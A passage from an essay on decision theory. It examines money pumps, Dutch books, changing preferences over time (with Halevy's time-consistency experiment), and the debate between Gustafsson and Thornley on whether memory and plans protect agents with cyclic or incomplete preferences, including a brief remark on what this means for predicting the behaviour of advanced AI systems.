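The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests building in this kind of discipline by keeping the ordinary expected-utility rule and putting limits on the utility function. Suppose Maurice values home at 3, Rome at 2 and mountaineering at 1, and loses 3 whenever he stays at home out of cowardice. This reproduces all his choices, since cowardly staying at home is worth 0. It also predicts that if he is offered a rafting trip that he values at −1, he will stay at home and put up with being a coward. If he goes rafting, the model is wrong. Baccelli and Mongin have doubts about how practical such models would be for regret, but a fixed penalty at least lets further choices test Maurice's excuse, unlike a special dislike for one pairing of car companies.

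### Maurice meets a dealer

A money pump might seem to settle which description is right, since Maurice either loses money or he doesn't. Using the same values, suppose he holds a ticket for a mountaineering trip and will pay $1 for any swap he likes.

| What happens | What he has then | Value to him |
|---|---|---|
| He starts with the ticket | Mountaineering | 1 |
| He pays $1 to swap | Rome | 2 |
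| He pays $1 to swap | Home, without cowardice | 3 |
| The dealer offers him mountaineering | Home, with cowardice if he refuses | 0 |
| He pays $1 to swap | Mountaineering | 1 |

Maurice is back with his mountaineering trip and $3 poorer, although his preferences among the four outcomes are transitive. Each swap raised the value of what he had by 1, but the dealer's offer lowered it by 3, because he could no longer stay at home without being a coward.

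Broome thinks this shows nothing about Maurice's rationality. He compares the dealer to someone who steals a man's shirt and then sells it back to him. Filipović answers that the dealer has no secret information and doesn't trick Maurice. If money pumps are supposed to show why people should have transitive preferences, then people with transitive preferences ought to be safe from them, and Maurice isn't.

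Broome seems right about Maurice, and Filipović seems right about the money-pump argument. The pump works only on goods that a dealer can swap, such as trips, and a dealer can't swap "home without cowardice". Treating Maurice's $3 loss as proof of incoherence assumes that staying at home is a single outcome. Filipović would describe outcomes in that coarser way and accept that some reasonable people have cyclic preferences. Such people needn't lose money if they settle for the first acceptable option instead of always trading up. A 2016 review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig covered more than 100 studies of people violating the axioms and found no evidence that anyone had pumped them for money.

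### Shirts for different days

The commenter fbacus, who answered nostalgebraist with the Monday shirts, also describes someone who likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays. She pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and $1 to swap back every Monday. If she starts with a red shirt and $10, she has a green shirt and $9 on Saturday, and a red shirt and $8 on Monday. She spends $104 a year on swaps.

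If an observer records only colours and money, the agent's preferences seem to form a cycle. She gave up red and $10 for green and $9, then gave that up for red and $8, yet she presumably prefers red and $10 to red and $8. The cycle disappears once the observer also records the day, because the agent is paying to wear the right colour on the right day. She can keep doing this for a year without being incoherent, just as she can keep paying for haircuts.

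The man with the ticket for next Monday's shirt can't use this defence, because all three of his swaps concerned the same Monday. Only enjoyment of the trading itself could make up for the dollar he lost. An observer who calls him incoherent has to assume that his earlier swaps don't affect which outcomes he prefers. fbacus considers this a fairly safe assumption about people.

Assuming that both of them want money, the verdicts depend on what the observer includes in an outcome.

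| What an outcome includes | Swaps every weekend | Trades tickets for Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and money | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| Colour, money and day worn | Coherent | Incoherent |
| Colour, money, day worn and past trades | Coherent | Coherent |

"Coherent" here means only that some coherent ranking fits the choices. Neither person does anything different from one row to the next.

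A tester therefore has to decide which differences to assume the agent ignores. Grouping world-histories that differ only in those ways, and treating each group as one outcome, is called coarse-graining. If the groups are too small, none appears on two menus and no choices can conflict. In a formal model, adding a single bit of memory to the state can be enough to hide a conflict. If the groups are too large, the polite guest and the weekend shirt-swapper both fail the test. The tester has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find some difference that would excuse the agent. An agent that fails may have incoherent preferences, or it may care about something the tester assumed it would ignore.

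The tester can sometimes check that assumption separately. If an agent likes paying to go round a cycle, fbacus proposes offering it a choice about whether to go round during some future period, and looking for cycles among its preferences about that. A simpler check for the ticket-holder would be to offer him another three swaps that end with the same shirt. If the first three were worth a dollar to him as entertainment, he should be willing to pay about a dollar for three more. If he refused and said the novelty had worn off, the tester would have to find out whether his tastes had changed since the first round.

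## Is an agent incoherent when its preferences change?

The man with the shirt tickets may have grown tired of swapping. Nobody would call a woman incoherent because she loved liquorice at six and can't stand it at thirty. But she contradicts herself if she prefers liquorice to toffee and toffee to liquorice on the same afternoon, and sees no difference between the two comparisons. Philosophers call a requirement synchronic if it concerns how things should be at one time and diachronic if it concerns how they should be across times, as *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* explains. The axioms of decision theory are synchronic, so they don't limit how much her tastes may change between six and thirty.

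Every series of trades takes time, so an observer needs to know whether a difference between times can ever be incoherent.

### Two people and one bookmaker

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. A money pump is roughly the equivalent for preferences. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 75% chance of rain on Saturday, and Ben thinks there is a 65% chance. A bookmaker sells Anna a ticket for $75 that pays $100 if it rains, and sells Ben a ticket for $35 that pays $100 if it stays dry. Each considers the price fair. Exactly one ticket will pay, so together they spend $110 and get $100 back.

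Neither Anna nor Ben is irrational. They disagree about the weather, and the bookmaker has profited from it. In 1991, the philosopher David Christensen pointed out in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* that a bookmaker can exploit one person at two times in the same way. If Anna is 75% confident on Wednesday and 65% confident on Thursday, he can sell her both tickets and make the same $10. Her loss alone doesn't show that she was irrational, unless we already assume that she must agree with her earlier self even though she needn't agree with Ben.

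The best-known Dutch books over time concern learning. The standard rule, conditionalization, requires that when you learn E, your new confidence in H equal your old confidence in H given E. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* gives a numerical example of what can happen to someone who breaks this rule. Let E be that Thursday's forecast predicts rain, and H that it rains on Saturday. On Wednesday, Anna gives E a 50% chance, and H a 75% chance if E is true. But if she hears the forecast predict rain, she will become only 65% confident of H. The bookmaker offers her two bets on Wednesday and, if the forecast predicts rain, a third on Thursday.

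| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast predicts rain, and it rains | +$25 | +$5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| Forecast predicts rain, and it stays dry | −$75 | +$5 | +$65 | −$5 |
| Forecast does not predict rain | $0 | −$5 | no bet | −$5 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero given Anna's beliefs at the time, and the bookmaker adds a penny each day so that she wants to accept. She loses almost $5 whatever the weather.

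Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Here the two prisoners are Anna on Wednesday and Anna on Thursday. He defends what he calls time-slice rationality, the view that what you ought to believe at a time depends on your mental state then, and that your past and future selves have no more authority over you than other people do. One of his arguments uses a machine that destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original traveller. Hedden thinks we can use each copy's evidence to work out what she should believe, without settling that question.

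His article is about beliefs, but a change of preferences can lead to the same kind of loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman with left-wing ideals who expects to become conservative. Suppose the nobleman can give $50,000 to left-wing causes at twenty and $50,000 to right-wing causes at sixty, and that the two gifts would cancel out.

| Rank | At twenty | At sixty |
|---|---|---|
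| Best | Left-wing gift only | Right-wing gift only |
| Second | No gifts | No gifts |
| Third | Both gifts | Both gifts |
| Worst | Right-wing gift only | Left-wing gift only |

At twenty he prefers to give regardless of what he will do later, and at sixty he prefers to give regardless of what he did earlier. He ends up $100,000 poorer. At both ages, he ranks this outcome below "no gifts", and neither ranking contains a cycle. An agent's choices can therefore leave it worse off by the preferences it had at each choice, even though those preferences were coherent each time.

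Skyrms (1993) thinks critics such as Christensen overlook that coherence also applies to a person's strategy for changing her beliefs, which involves more than the beliefs she holds on two days. On Wednesday Anna already has a way of responding to the forecast, and the bookmaker can use it to design his bets. This seems a fair complaint against someone who plans to respond badly, but its implications are less clear for someone who has no such plan and just changes her mind on Thursday. An observer who sees only the two levels of confidence can't tell these cases apart.

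Hedden uses the example of Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without learning anything new, to explain why some changes look irrational. Hedden holds that a body of evidence supports only one state of belief, so Frank must be wrong for most of the day. This explanation is harder to apply to preferences, because no evidence settles whether red shirts are nicer than green ones. If Frank changed his favourite colour every hour, he might never be wrong. Anyone who still thinks he is irrational needs a reason that concerns how his preferences at different times fit together, and the usual one is that he can't carry out a plan.

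### Plans that the planner will disobey

The economist Robert Strotz studied this problem long before the philosophers' debate, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considers a person who decides today how to spread his consumption over the coming years. At date τ, the person values a plan by multiplying the enjoyment it gives at each date t by a weight λ(t − τ), then adding up the results. The weight depends on how far away the date is, so it changes as the date gets closer.

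Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to enjoyment this year, 0.5 to enjoyment next year and 0.4 to enjoyment the year after. In 1956 she is choosing between a holiday in 1957 that would give her 10 units of enjoyment and one in 1958 that would give her 15. With her weights applied, they are worth 5 and 6 to her in 1956, so she plans to wait for the later one. In 1957 they are worth 10 and 7.5, so she takes the earlier one. She has learned nothing new about either holiday, and she could have predicted the change.

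Strotz proved that people with such weights will, in general, keep to their plans only if each extra year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, so that λ(t) = kᵗ. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the holidays are worth 8 and 9.6 in 1956, and 10 and 12 in 1957. The second holiday is worth more in both years, so she waits, as she planned.

Strotz sees "nothing patently irrational" in a conflict between a person's earlier plan and their later preferences, although he is often cited for the view that rational people should be consistent over time. He thinks it would be irrational to follow yesterday's plan if it is no longer the best one. But he does require people to take the conflict into account when they plan. They can bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz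 bound himself by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he gave up the interest he could have earned on earlier payments.

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond examined the choices of people with changing tastes, using the example of a potential addict. The man's first choice is to try a drug and then stop, his second is never to try it, and his last is to become addicted. But once he has tried it, he will prefer to continue. If he foresees this, he abstains. If a treatment made addiction impossible, he would try the drug and stop.

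Although the man's preferences are consistent at every moment, an observer who records only the final results will find a violation of the weak axiom. He chose abstaining when "try it and stop" was on the menu, and chose "try it and stop" when abstaining was on the menu. The violation disappears if the observer knows that the man would not have stopped without the treatment. Strotz likewise treats expected disobedience as a further limit on what a person can do, like a shortage of money.

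Changing tastes can also have no visible effect on behaviour. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* shows that, in one popular model of people who overvalue the present, the best consumption plan is the same as that of someone with an unchanging utility function. An observer may learn more by letting people choose which options they will have later. A man who pays to remove an option evidently expects to misuse it, or at least to be tempted by it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, work out the conditions under which preferences among future decision problems identify someone who plans as Strotz recommends.

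Whether someone should resist a change in their preferences is a separate question. A student who expects university to weaken her religious belief may see this as learning or as corruption. Spohn's *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* argues that the standard economic models have trouble with such differences, because the same formal model can describe situations in which different strategies seem reasonable.

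### Forgetting

Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984 that connects present beliefs with future ones. His principle, Reflection, requires you to defer to the beliefs you expect to have. If P₀ is your confidence now and P₁ is your confidence later, then

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n.

Hedden gives an example in which the principle is sensible. An envelope on your desk contains your blood test results. If someone tells you that you will be optimistic about your health after opening it, you should be optimistic now. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, and the three bets in Anna's table can serve as one if E is the proposition that she will be 65% confident of H on Thursday.

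Forgetting makes the principle much less plausible. In 1991 the philosopher William Talbott pointed out that he was certain of having eaten spaghetti for dinner one evening, but would be far from certain a year later. Reflection would require him to be just as uncertain that evening. Conditionalization has trouble with forgetting too, because it changes beliefs only when someone learns something, and Talbott will have learned nothing that counts against his having eaten spaghetti.

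A bookmaker can exploit forgetting. Suppose a woman eats cereal about one morning in ten and is certain that she had it this morning. He sells her a ticket for $99 that pays $100 if she had cereal today. A year later she no longer remembers. If nothing about the ticket reminds her, it seems worth $10, so she sells it back for $11 and has lost $88. Anyone with an ordinary memory is vulnerable to this, so it is hard to believe that vulnerability to loss over time is always a sign of irrationality.

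We can amend Reflection so that it doesn't apply when you expect to become irrational or lose evidence. Hedden thinks this deals with the counterexamples, though he wants a more general rule about deferring to anyone who is better informed. But an observer still has to work out when an agent has lost evidence, which can happen without the agent forgetting anything. Hedden discusses a traveller to Shangri-La whose guardians toss a coin to decide his route. He keeps his memories if he goes by the mountains, but if he goes by the sea, the guardians replace them on arrival with memories of the mountains. He goes by the mountains and remembers it perfectly. Once he arrives, his memories would be the same whichever way he had come, so he should be only 50% confident that they are real. Someone who offered him bets before and after his arrival would see a sharp change in his betting, with no forgetting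 or obvious news to explain it.

### Three questions about $100

An observer can investigate what kind of change occurred without first deciding whether it was irrational. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) reports an experiment that separates three properties researchers had often treated as one. Suppose an experimenter asks a student these questions.

| Question | When she answers | Sooner payment | Later payment |
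|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Week 0 | $100 in week 0 | $110 in week 1 |
| Planning | Week 0 | $100 in week 4 | $110 in week 5 |
| Repeat | Week 4 | $100 in week 4 | $110 in week 5 |

- Stationarity means that her ranking at a given time doesn't change if we delay both payments equally. We test it by comparing the immediate and planning answers.
- Time invariance means that her ranking doesn't change if we move the payments and the date of the question by the same amount. We test it by comparing the immediate and repeat answers.
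- Time consistency means that her ranking of two dated payments doesn't change if we move only the date of the question. We test it by comparing the planning and repeat answers.

Any two of these properties imply the third, so an agent cannot violate exactly one of them. If her preferences are stationary, her immediate answer matches her planning answer. If they are also time invariant, her immediate answer matches her repeat answer. Her planning and repeat answers must then match, as time consistency requires. The same reasoning works for the other two pairs, and Halevy proves the result for all amounts and delays.

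| Immediate | Planning | Repeat | Property that survives | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $110 | $100 | Time invariance | She always finds immediate money tempting |
| $110 | $110 | $100 | Stationarity | She is short of cash in week 4 |
| $100 | $110 | $110 | Time consistency | She doesn't yet trust the experimenter to pay |

Many earlier experiments asked only the immediate and planning questions and, when the answers differed, predicted that people would abandon their plans. That prediction assumes time invariance. The two answers don't contradict each other, since they concern different dates. Strotz mentions someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. He may prefer champagne that day to a slightly better bottle the day after, but prefer to wait for the better bottle if both dates were a week later, without ever disagreeing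 with his future self. Schwarz makes a similar point about wine in *Time consistency and stationarity*, and finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

Halevy's participants were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, whose weekly classes made it easy for them to answer again and collect their money. On each line of a list, they chose between $100 and a payment a week later, which rose down the list from $99 to $110 in $1 steps. The line at which a student switched to the later payment showed how much she required to wait. Similar lists offered $10 instead of $100. Four weeks later, the students again filled in the lists that offered immediate payment, without seeing their earlier answers, and a coin toss decided whether their old or new choices for that week would count.

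A student might have repeated her answer just to avoid depending on the coin. Halevy therefore ran a second version with a five-week gap. Students in this version didn't know what the second session would involve, and only their new choices counted for the later payment. After exclusions, the main experiment had 117 students and the second version had 59. These are the results from the $100 lists.

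| Properties satisfied | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time consistency only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

If we count only exact matches, 48% of students in the main experiment and 42% in the second version were time consistent. But a student who is indifferent on one line may reasonably switch on that line or the next. If we ignore differences of a dollar, the figures rise to 60% and 56%.

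Students' answers in the first session would have been a poor guide to who would change their minds. In the main experiment, 25 students gave matching answers in week 0 but departed from them in week 4, while 15 gave different answers in week 0 but kept to their plans. Predicting time consistency from stationarity would therefore have been wrong for 40 of the 117 students, or about a third.

Halevy had found similar results in a smaller experiment in 2009. Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring Hyperbolic Discounting*, made the three-way comparison in a field experiment instead of a classroom. The type of reward may also matter. Halevy discusses a study by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger in which people were time inconsistent about effort but consistent about money. He suspects the design explains the difference, because participants made their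 first decisions about effort in a laboratory and their later ones online.

The experiment can't show why a student changed her answer. Some students probably needed cash. In the main experiment, 25 students refused every delayed payment, even $110, on at least one of the lists that offered $100 immediately, and only four of them were time invariant. Leaving out these 25 raises the share of time-consistent students from 48% to 55%, so a shortage of cash may explain some of the changes but probably not all. A student may also have learned something between the sessions, such as whether the experimenter really pays.

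Such a student might even have kept to her plan. Suppose she intended in week 0 to wait for the larger payment unless an unexpected bill arrived, and then one did. She could not express that condition on the lists, so her answers count as time inconsistent. A student who copied her first answers from memory would count as time consistent even if her preferences had changed.

Halevy also assumes that each student has a complete and transitive ranking at each date, so his categories describe differences between dates and can't reveal a conflict between preferences held at the same date. Ten students in the main experiment appeared to have such conflicts, because they switched back and forth on a single list. For example, a student might take $103 next week over $100 now, but $100 now over $104 next week. If she also prefers $104 to $103 on the same day, either her preferences form a cycle or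 she ticked the wrong box. Halevy left these ten students out of the main analysis, though including them made no significant difference to his results.

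## Does memory protect an agent with cyclic preferences from being exposed?

A student can hide a change in her preferences by copying her old answers from memory, and memory may also help to hide a preference cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. When two cups taste the same, she prefers the one with less sugar, but she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three lumps to one. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

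Suppose a waiter brings her A. He offers to swap it for C, then C for B, and finally B for A at a charge of 10 cents. She would rather pay the charge and have A than keep B, but she would rather have C than pay the charge and have A. If she accepts every offer, she ends up with A again and 10 cents poorer, which is a standard money pump. But she could also remember that she started with A, notice that she would be paying to get it back, and refuse the last swap. Her choices then wouldn't form a cycle, even though her preferences still would. One objection to the whole argument is therefore that money pumps seem to work only on agents with no memory.

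### Planning ahead

Whether she escapes depends on how she uses what she knows. Decision theorists distinguish several kinds of chooser:

- A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one she will ever make.
- A naive chooser picks a plan with a result she likes and starts on it, without asking whether she will want to finish it.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices, starting with the last, and takes them into account when she makes the earlier ones. This method is called backward induction.
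- A resolute chooser adopts a plan and follows it, even where she would choose differently if she hadn't adopted it.

A myopic drinker accepts all three swaps. A naive one has trouble choosing a plan, because each cup is worse than some other cup. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option only if some alternative is preferred both to it and to everything it beats. This rule excludes paying for A, since free A is better in every comparison, but it permits A, B and C. So the drinker may set out to get B and accept the first two swaps. Free A is then no longer available, and she prefers A with a charge to B, so she pays even though she knew all the offers in advance.

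A sophisticated drinker does better. Like the stamp collector who reasons backwards, she accepts the first swap but refuses the second, because it would lead her to pay for A. She ends up drinking C. An observer sees her keep C when she could have had B, and records that she likes C at least as much as B, although she actually prefers B. She behaves like someone who likes C best and has no cyclic preferences.

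### A pump for people with foresight

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, rearrange the offers so that looking ahead leads to a loss. The waiter again brings A and explains all the offers in advance. The drinker can first pay 10 cents to keep A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B for free. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C, also for free. The offers end as soon as she accepts one. She works backwards from the last offer.

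| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she expects | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | C |
| Second | B | C | B |
| First | A, 10 cents poorer | B | A, 10 cents poorer |

She pays 10 cents for the coffee already in front of her, which she could have kept by saying no three times. A myopic drinker would avoid the loss by refusing to pay for A, refusing to swap it for B, and then taking C for nothing.

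Backward induction has a known weakness here. The reasoning in the table relies on the drinker choosing sensibly at the third offer, but she reaches that offer only by refusing B, which is a mistake by the same reasoning. Someone who has just made a mistake might not trust herself to choose well next time. An earlier pump, which repeated offers that the agent had refused, depended on that trust. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need only assume that the agent is rational, and trusts herself to be, at offers she can reach without making a mistake.

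Suppose she could reach all three offers without making a mistake. She would take C at the third, so refusing B at the second would be a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. At least one of her first two refusals must therefore be a mistake. If the first isn't, then the second is, and she would take B at the second offer. But then refusing the first offer gets her B when she could have had A for 10 cents, so the first refusal is a mistake after all.

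The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested that such an agent should avoid, where possible, any option that may lead to a result she wouldn't pick from the full list of plans. The drinker would never pick "A with a charge" from that list, so she would refuse the first offer. Gustafsson thinks the reasoning above still applies to her, and he designs another pump that works even if she follows Ahmed's rule. She holds a free ticket with equal chances of A, B and C. After the draw, the waiter will offer her the cup she prefers to the one she has won, for 20 cents, and she will accept. That swaps A for C, B for A, or C for B, so her chances of each cup stay equal, but she loses 20 cents. Before the draw, he offers to cancel the later swap for 10 cents. She wouldn't choose to lose either amount over simply keeping the free ticket, but she expects to lose one or the other, so she pays the 10 cents.

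In both money pumps, an observer sees the agent pay once and does not see it trade in a cycle. Someone who pays to have an option removed because he expects to be tempted by it would look much the same, as would someone who pays because he finds waiters annoying.

### Does the past give reasons?

The drinker could get A without paying if she refused C at the third offer, even though she prefers C to A. Gustafsson thinks refusing would be irrational. His argument relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face and where each one leads. The principle holds that whether an option is rational at some point in the tree depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach.

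This claim is about the drinker's reasons and doesn't require her to forget anything. Gustafsson has said in an online discussion of his book that he isn't assuming agents have poor memories. She may remember all three offers perfectly, but an offer that has gone doesn't give her a reason to refuse the one in front of her. Her memories can still be evidence about the remaining options. If the waiter's last cup was cold, she may reasonably expect the next one to be cold too.

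The past can also affect what the remaining options are. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. After Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although she could still give it to Benjamin. Machina took this as a case where part of the decision tree matters even though it can no longer be reached. Gustafsson answers that giving Benjamin the treat after he has lost the toss is unfair, and that this makes it a different outcome.

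If unfairness can make an outcome different, the drinker might say that the humiliation of paying for coffee she could have kept for free can too. Gustafsson wants to allow the mother's distinction and reject the drinker's. He treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, which is close to Broome's rule. He thinks rationality requires indifference to having been pumped, because the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost once it has gone. As with Maurice and his fear of being a coward, applying the test requires a view about what is worth caring about, even though the test was supposed to concern only the structure of preferences.

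### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice, the main alternative to Separability, in 1990. He described it as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves", as quoted in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013). According to that paper, the fundamental problem with such an arrangement is whether it is psychologically feasible.

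Hedden compared the victim of a series of bets to two prisoners who each betray the other. Gustafsson objects that the prisoners want different things, whereas the victim of a money pump has the same preferences throughout and should find it easy to coordinate with herself. This seems to support McClennen. But if the drinker reaches the third offer, she prefers C to A, just as she did when she made her plan. No earlier self would mind if she took C, unlike in the case of Ulysses, whose earlier self wanted him to stay tied to the mast.

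Gustafsson asks what would make her keep A anyway, and finds a problem with each answer.

| How she sticks to A at the third offer | His objection |
|---|---|
| She prefers C but keeps A | It is irrational to choose against her own overall preference |
| Making the plan changed her preferences, and she now prefers A | She escaped by giving up the cycle, as the money-pump argument says she should |
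| Making the plan left her unable to accept C | She no longer faces the series of offers that the pump describes |
| She cares about following her plan, so "A, as planned" is better than "C, breaking the plan" | Her reasons for the plan have gone, and having once made it isn't a reason |

McClennen also considered an agent with a separate, higher-order wish to be steadfast. Gustafsson says that this wish belongs with the agent's other preferences, so the last row applies again.

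The objection to changing her preferences seems right. If the drinker has to stop preferring C to A to avoid a loss, avoiding it is no defence of her original preferences. The first objection will persuade only those who already think that a plan can't justify choosing against a preference. But an observer sees the same behaviour from all four drinkers, who keep A and pay nothing. One still has a cycle, one has lost it, one couldn't have accepted, and one ranks outcomes that the observer hasn't distinguished.

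Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, is more sympathetic to letting the agent use its past. Frederic Schick had proposed that the victim of a money pump should look back, notice the pattern in his choices, and stop. Piper points out that this works only if noticing the pattern leads the victim to make a resolution and keep it, so Schick's solution depends on McClennen's. On Piper's view, an agent that can't remember the past and plan accordingly isn't capable of rational choice.

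Another group of critics thinks agents should choose whole policies. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on Gustafsson's book, rejects Separability for this reason. It appeals to "updatelessness", which means choosing the policy that looks best at the start and following it whatever happens later. The usual motivation is a story based on one of Parfit's. A driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he can tell that she will pay him once they reach town. Once in town, she would gain nothing by paying, so a traveller who considers only her remaining options wouldn't pay, and the driver leaves her in the desert. He rescues a traveller who follows the best policy, because she would pay.

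A defender of Separability can reply that the driver rewards people for being irrational. Even if the drinker should choose between policies, her preferences don't tell her which one to pick. She can rule out paying for A. But to get A free, she must pass up C at the third offer; to get C, she must pass up B at the second; and to get B, she must refuse to pay for A at the first. Whichever cup she plans to have, at some point she must turn down a result she prefers to the one she will get.

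An agent with cyclic preferences could certainly use its memory to avoid being exposed, whether or not doing so is rational. Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001) shows that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. An agent that never trades can't be pumped either, though it misses some good offers. An observer who fails to pump an agent therefore can't conclude that its preferences are coherent.

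### When a plan only breaks ties

Memory more plausibly helps when an agent has no preference between two options. Suppose someone can't decide whether an apple or an orange is better. If she were indifferent, adding 10 cents to the apple would make her choose it. But if she still can't decide with the 10 cents added, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

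Suppose an agent prefers an apple (A) to an apple with a 10-cent charge (A-minus), but can't compare either with an orange (B). She starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B, then B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might accept both, and would then have paid 10 cents to get her apple back.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule to prevent this, under which an agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it previously turned down. The rule requires memory, because it can permit different choices from the same options, depending on what the agent turned down earlier.

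| What she remembers | Options now | Her preferences allow | The rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | B or A-minus | Either | Either |
| Turning down A for B | B or A-minus | Either | B only |

The fruit buyer keeps the orange and pays nothing. She isn't refusing anything she prefers, because her memory only breaks a tie. The coffee drinker could use the same rule to refuse the last swap in the standard money pump, but she would be refusing something she prefers.

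Thornley argues that this holds generally for agents that have transitive strict preferences, know the offers in advance and can reason backwards. Suppose an agent has given up A and now has to choose between X and Y. It prefers X to Y, but the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. An agent that reasoned backwards would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, so it wouldn't have given up A.

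Gustafsson replied that the buyer has no reason to rule out A-minus at the second offer, because the only other option is B, which she doesn't prefer to A-minus, and it shouldn't matter to her that she could once have had A. He also pointed out that preventing losses isn't enough to justify the rule, since she could prevent them equally well by completing her preferences. His book had already discussed the idea as the "Conservative Approach" to resolute choice, in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to.

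In the book, Gustafsson says the buyer's mistake is the first swap, because by giving up A she risks ending up with A-minus and has no chance of getting anything she prefers to A. He then describes a series of four offers in which this caution works against her. She again starts with the apple, the series ends once she accepts an offer, and she can't compare any apple in the series with any orange, whatever the charges.

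| Offer | If she accepts | A cautious buyer | A buyer who follows Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple, pays 10 cents | Accepts, because refusing could cost her 20 cents | Refuses |
| Second | Apple, pays 20 cents | Might accept or refuse | Refuses, having turned down the apple for 10 cents |
| Third | Orange, free | Accepts, because refusing could leave her paying for an orange | Might accept or refuse |
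| Fourth | Orange, pays 10 cents | Might accept or refuse | Refuses, having turned down a free orange |

The cautious buyer pays 10 cents at once, while the buyer who follows Thornley's rule leaves with a free apple or a free orange. The cautious buyer's fear is strange, since she is paying to avoid the risk that she herself will agree to pay 20 cents a moment later. Gustafsson would say that she can't count on refusing unless she has a reason to refuse at that point.

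The two philosophers are partly arguing about different things. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley is concerned with the prediction that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility, because otherwise they would make choices that leave them worse off for nothing. The prediction fails if a system can avoid such losses while keeping incomplete preferences, and a developer could build the rule into a system without settling whether the past gives reasons. Gustafsson doesn't see why artificial agents should differ from others in this respect, which may be right about what they ought to do but doesn't show that they will do it.

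The rule also makes an agent harder to test. Suppose a tester offers the fruit buyer a choice between an orange and an apple with a dollar, and she happens to take the orange. If he then offers her an orange or a plain apple, the rule makes her take the orange every time he asks, because she has already turned down something better than a plain apple. He could easily record a firm preference for oranges, when she has none and is choosing this way because of his first question. An agent like this will appear to have more complete preferences as it turns down more options.

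### Telling the refusals apart

Someone may refuse a swap because she prefers what she has, expects a later offer, or remembers an earlier one. A tester can find out whether she is looking ahead by changing only the later offers. The sophisticated coffee drinker refuses to swap C for B only because she expects to pay for A afterwards. If the waiter convinces her that there will be no third offer, she will take B. To test for a remembered rule, the tester changes the earlier offers instead. He can give someone B without ever letting her hold A, and see whether she will now pay 10 cents to swap it for A.

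This shows only that the earlier offers affect her choice. She might be following a rule, or she might resent the waiter or no longer like coffee with one lump. But it rules out the explanation that she always prefers B to A with a charge.

The most informative test is to offer each pair of cups separately, with no trades before or after, so that the agent has no later offer to foresee and no rejected cup to remember. Here is what five coffee drinkers would do in the original series, in the series that begins with a charge, and in the separate choices.

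| Drinker | Original series | Series that begins with a charge | Separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks A, then B, then C | Keeps A | Keeps A | No cycle |
| Ranks C, then B, then A | Gets C | Gets C | No cycle |
| Cyclic and myopic | Gets A, pays 10 cents | Gets C | Cycle |
| Cyclic and sophisticated | Gets C | Gets A, pays 10 cents | Cycle |
| Cyclic and resolved to keep A | Keeps A | Keeps A | Cycle |

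Either series alone would not tell some of these people apart. Running both exposes the myopic and sophisticated drinkers, but the resolute drinker behaves exactly like the first drinker in both series. Only offering the pairs separately distinguishes these two, because the resolute drinker then chooses C over A, even though she kept A in the series.

The tester needs three comparisons to detect the cycle and can't replace them with a single offer of all three cups. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that such a single offer would be enough to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences, because the agent would have to take one option while preferring another. Piper answers that if choices are the only evidence of preference, a single choice shows only which cup the drinker likes best. But by the third comparison, she may remember the first two and treat all three as a series, which the test was supposed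 to prevent.

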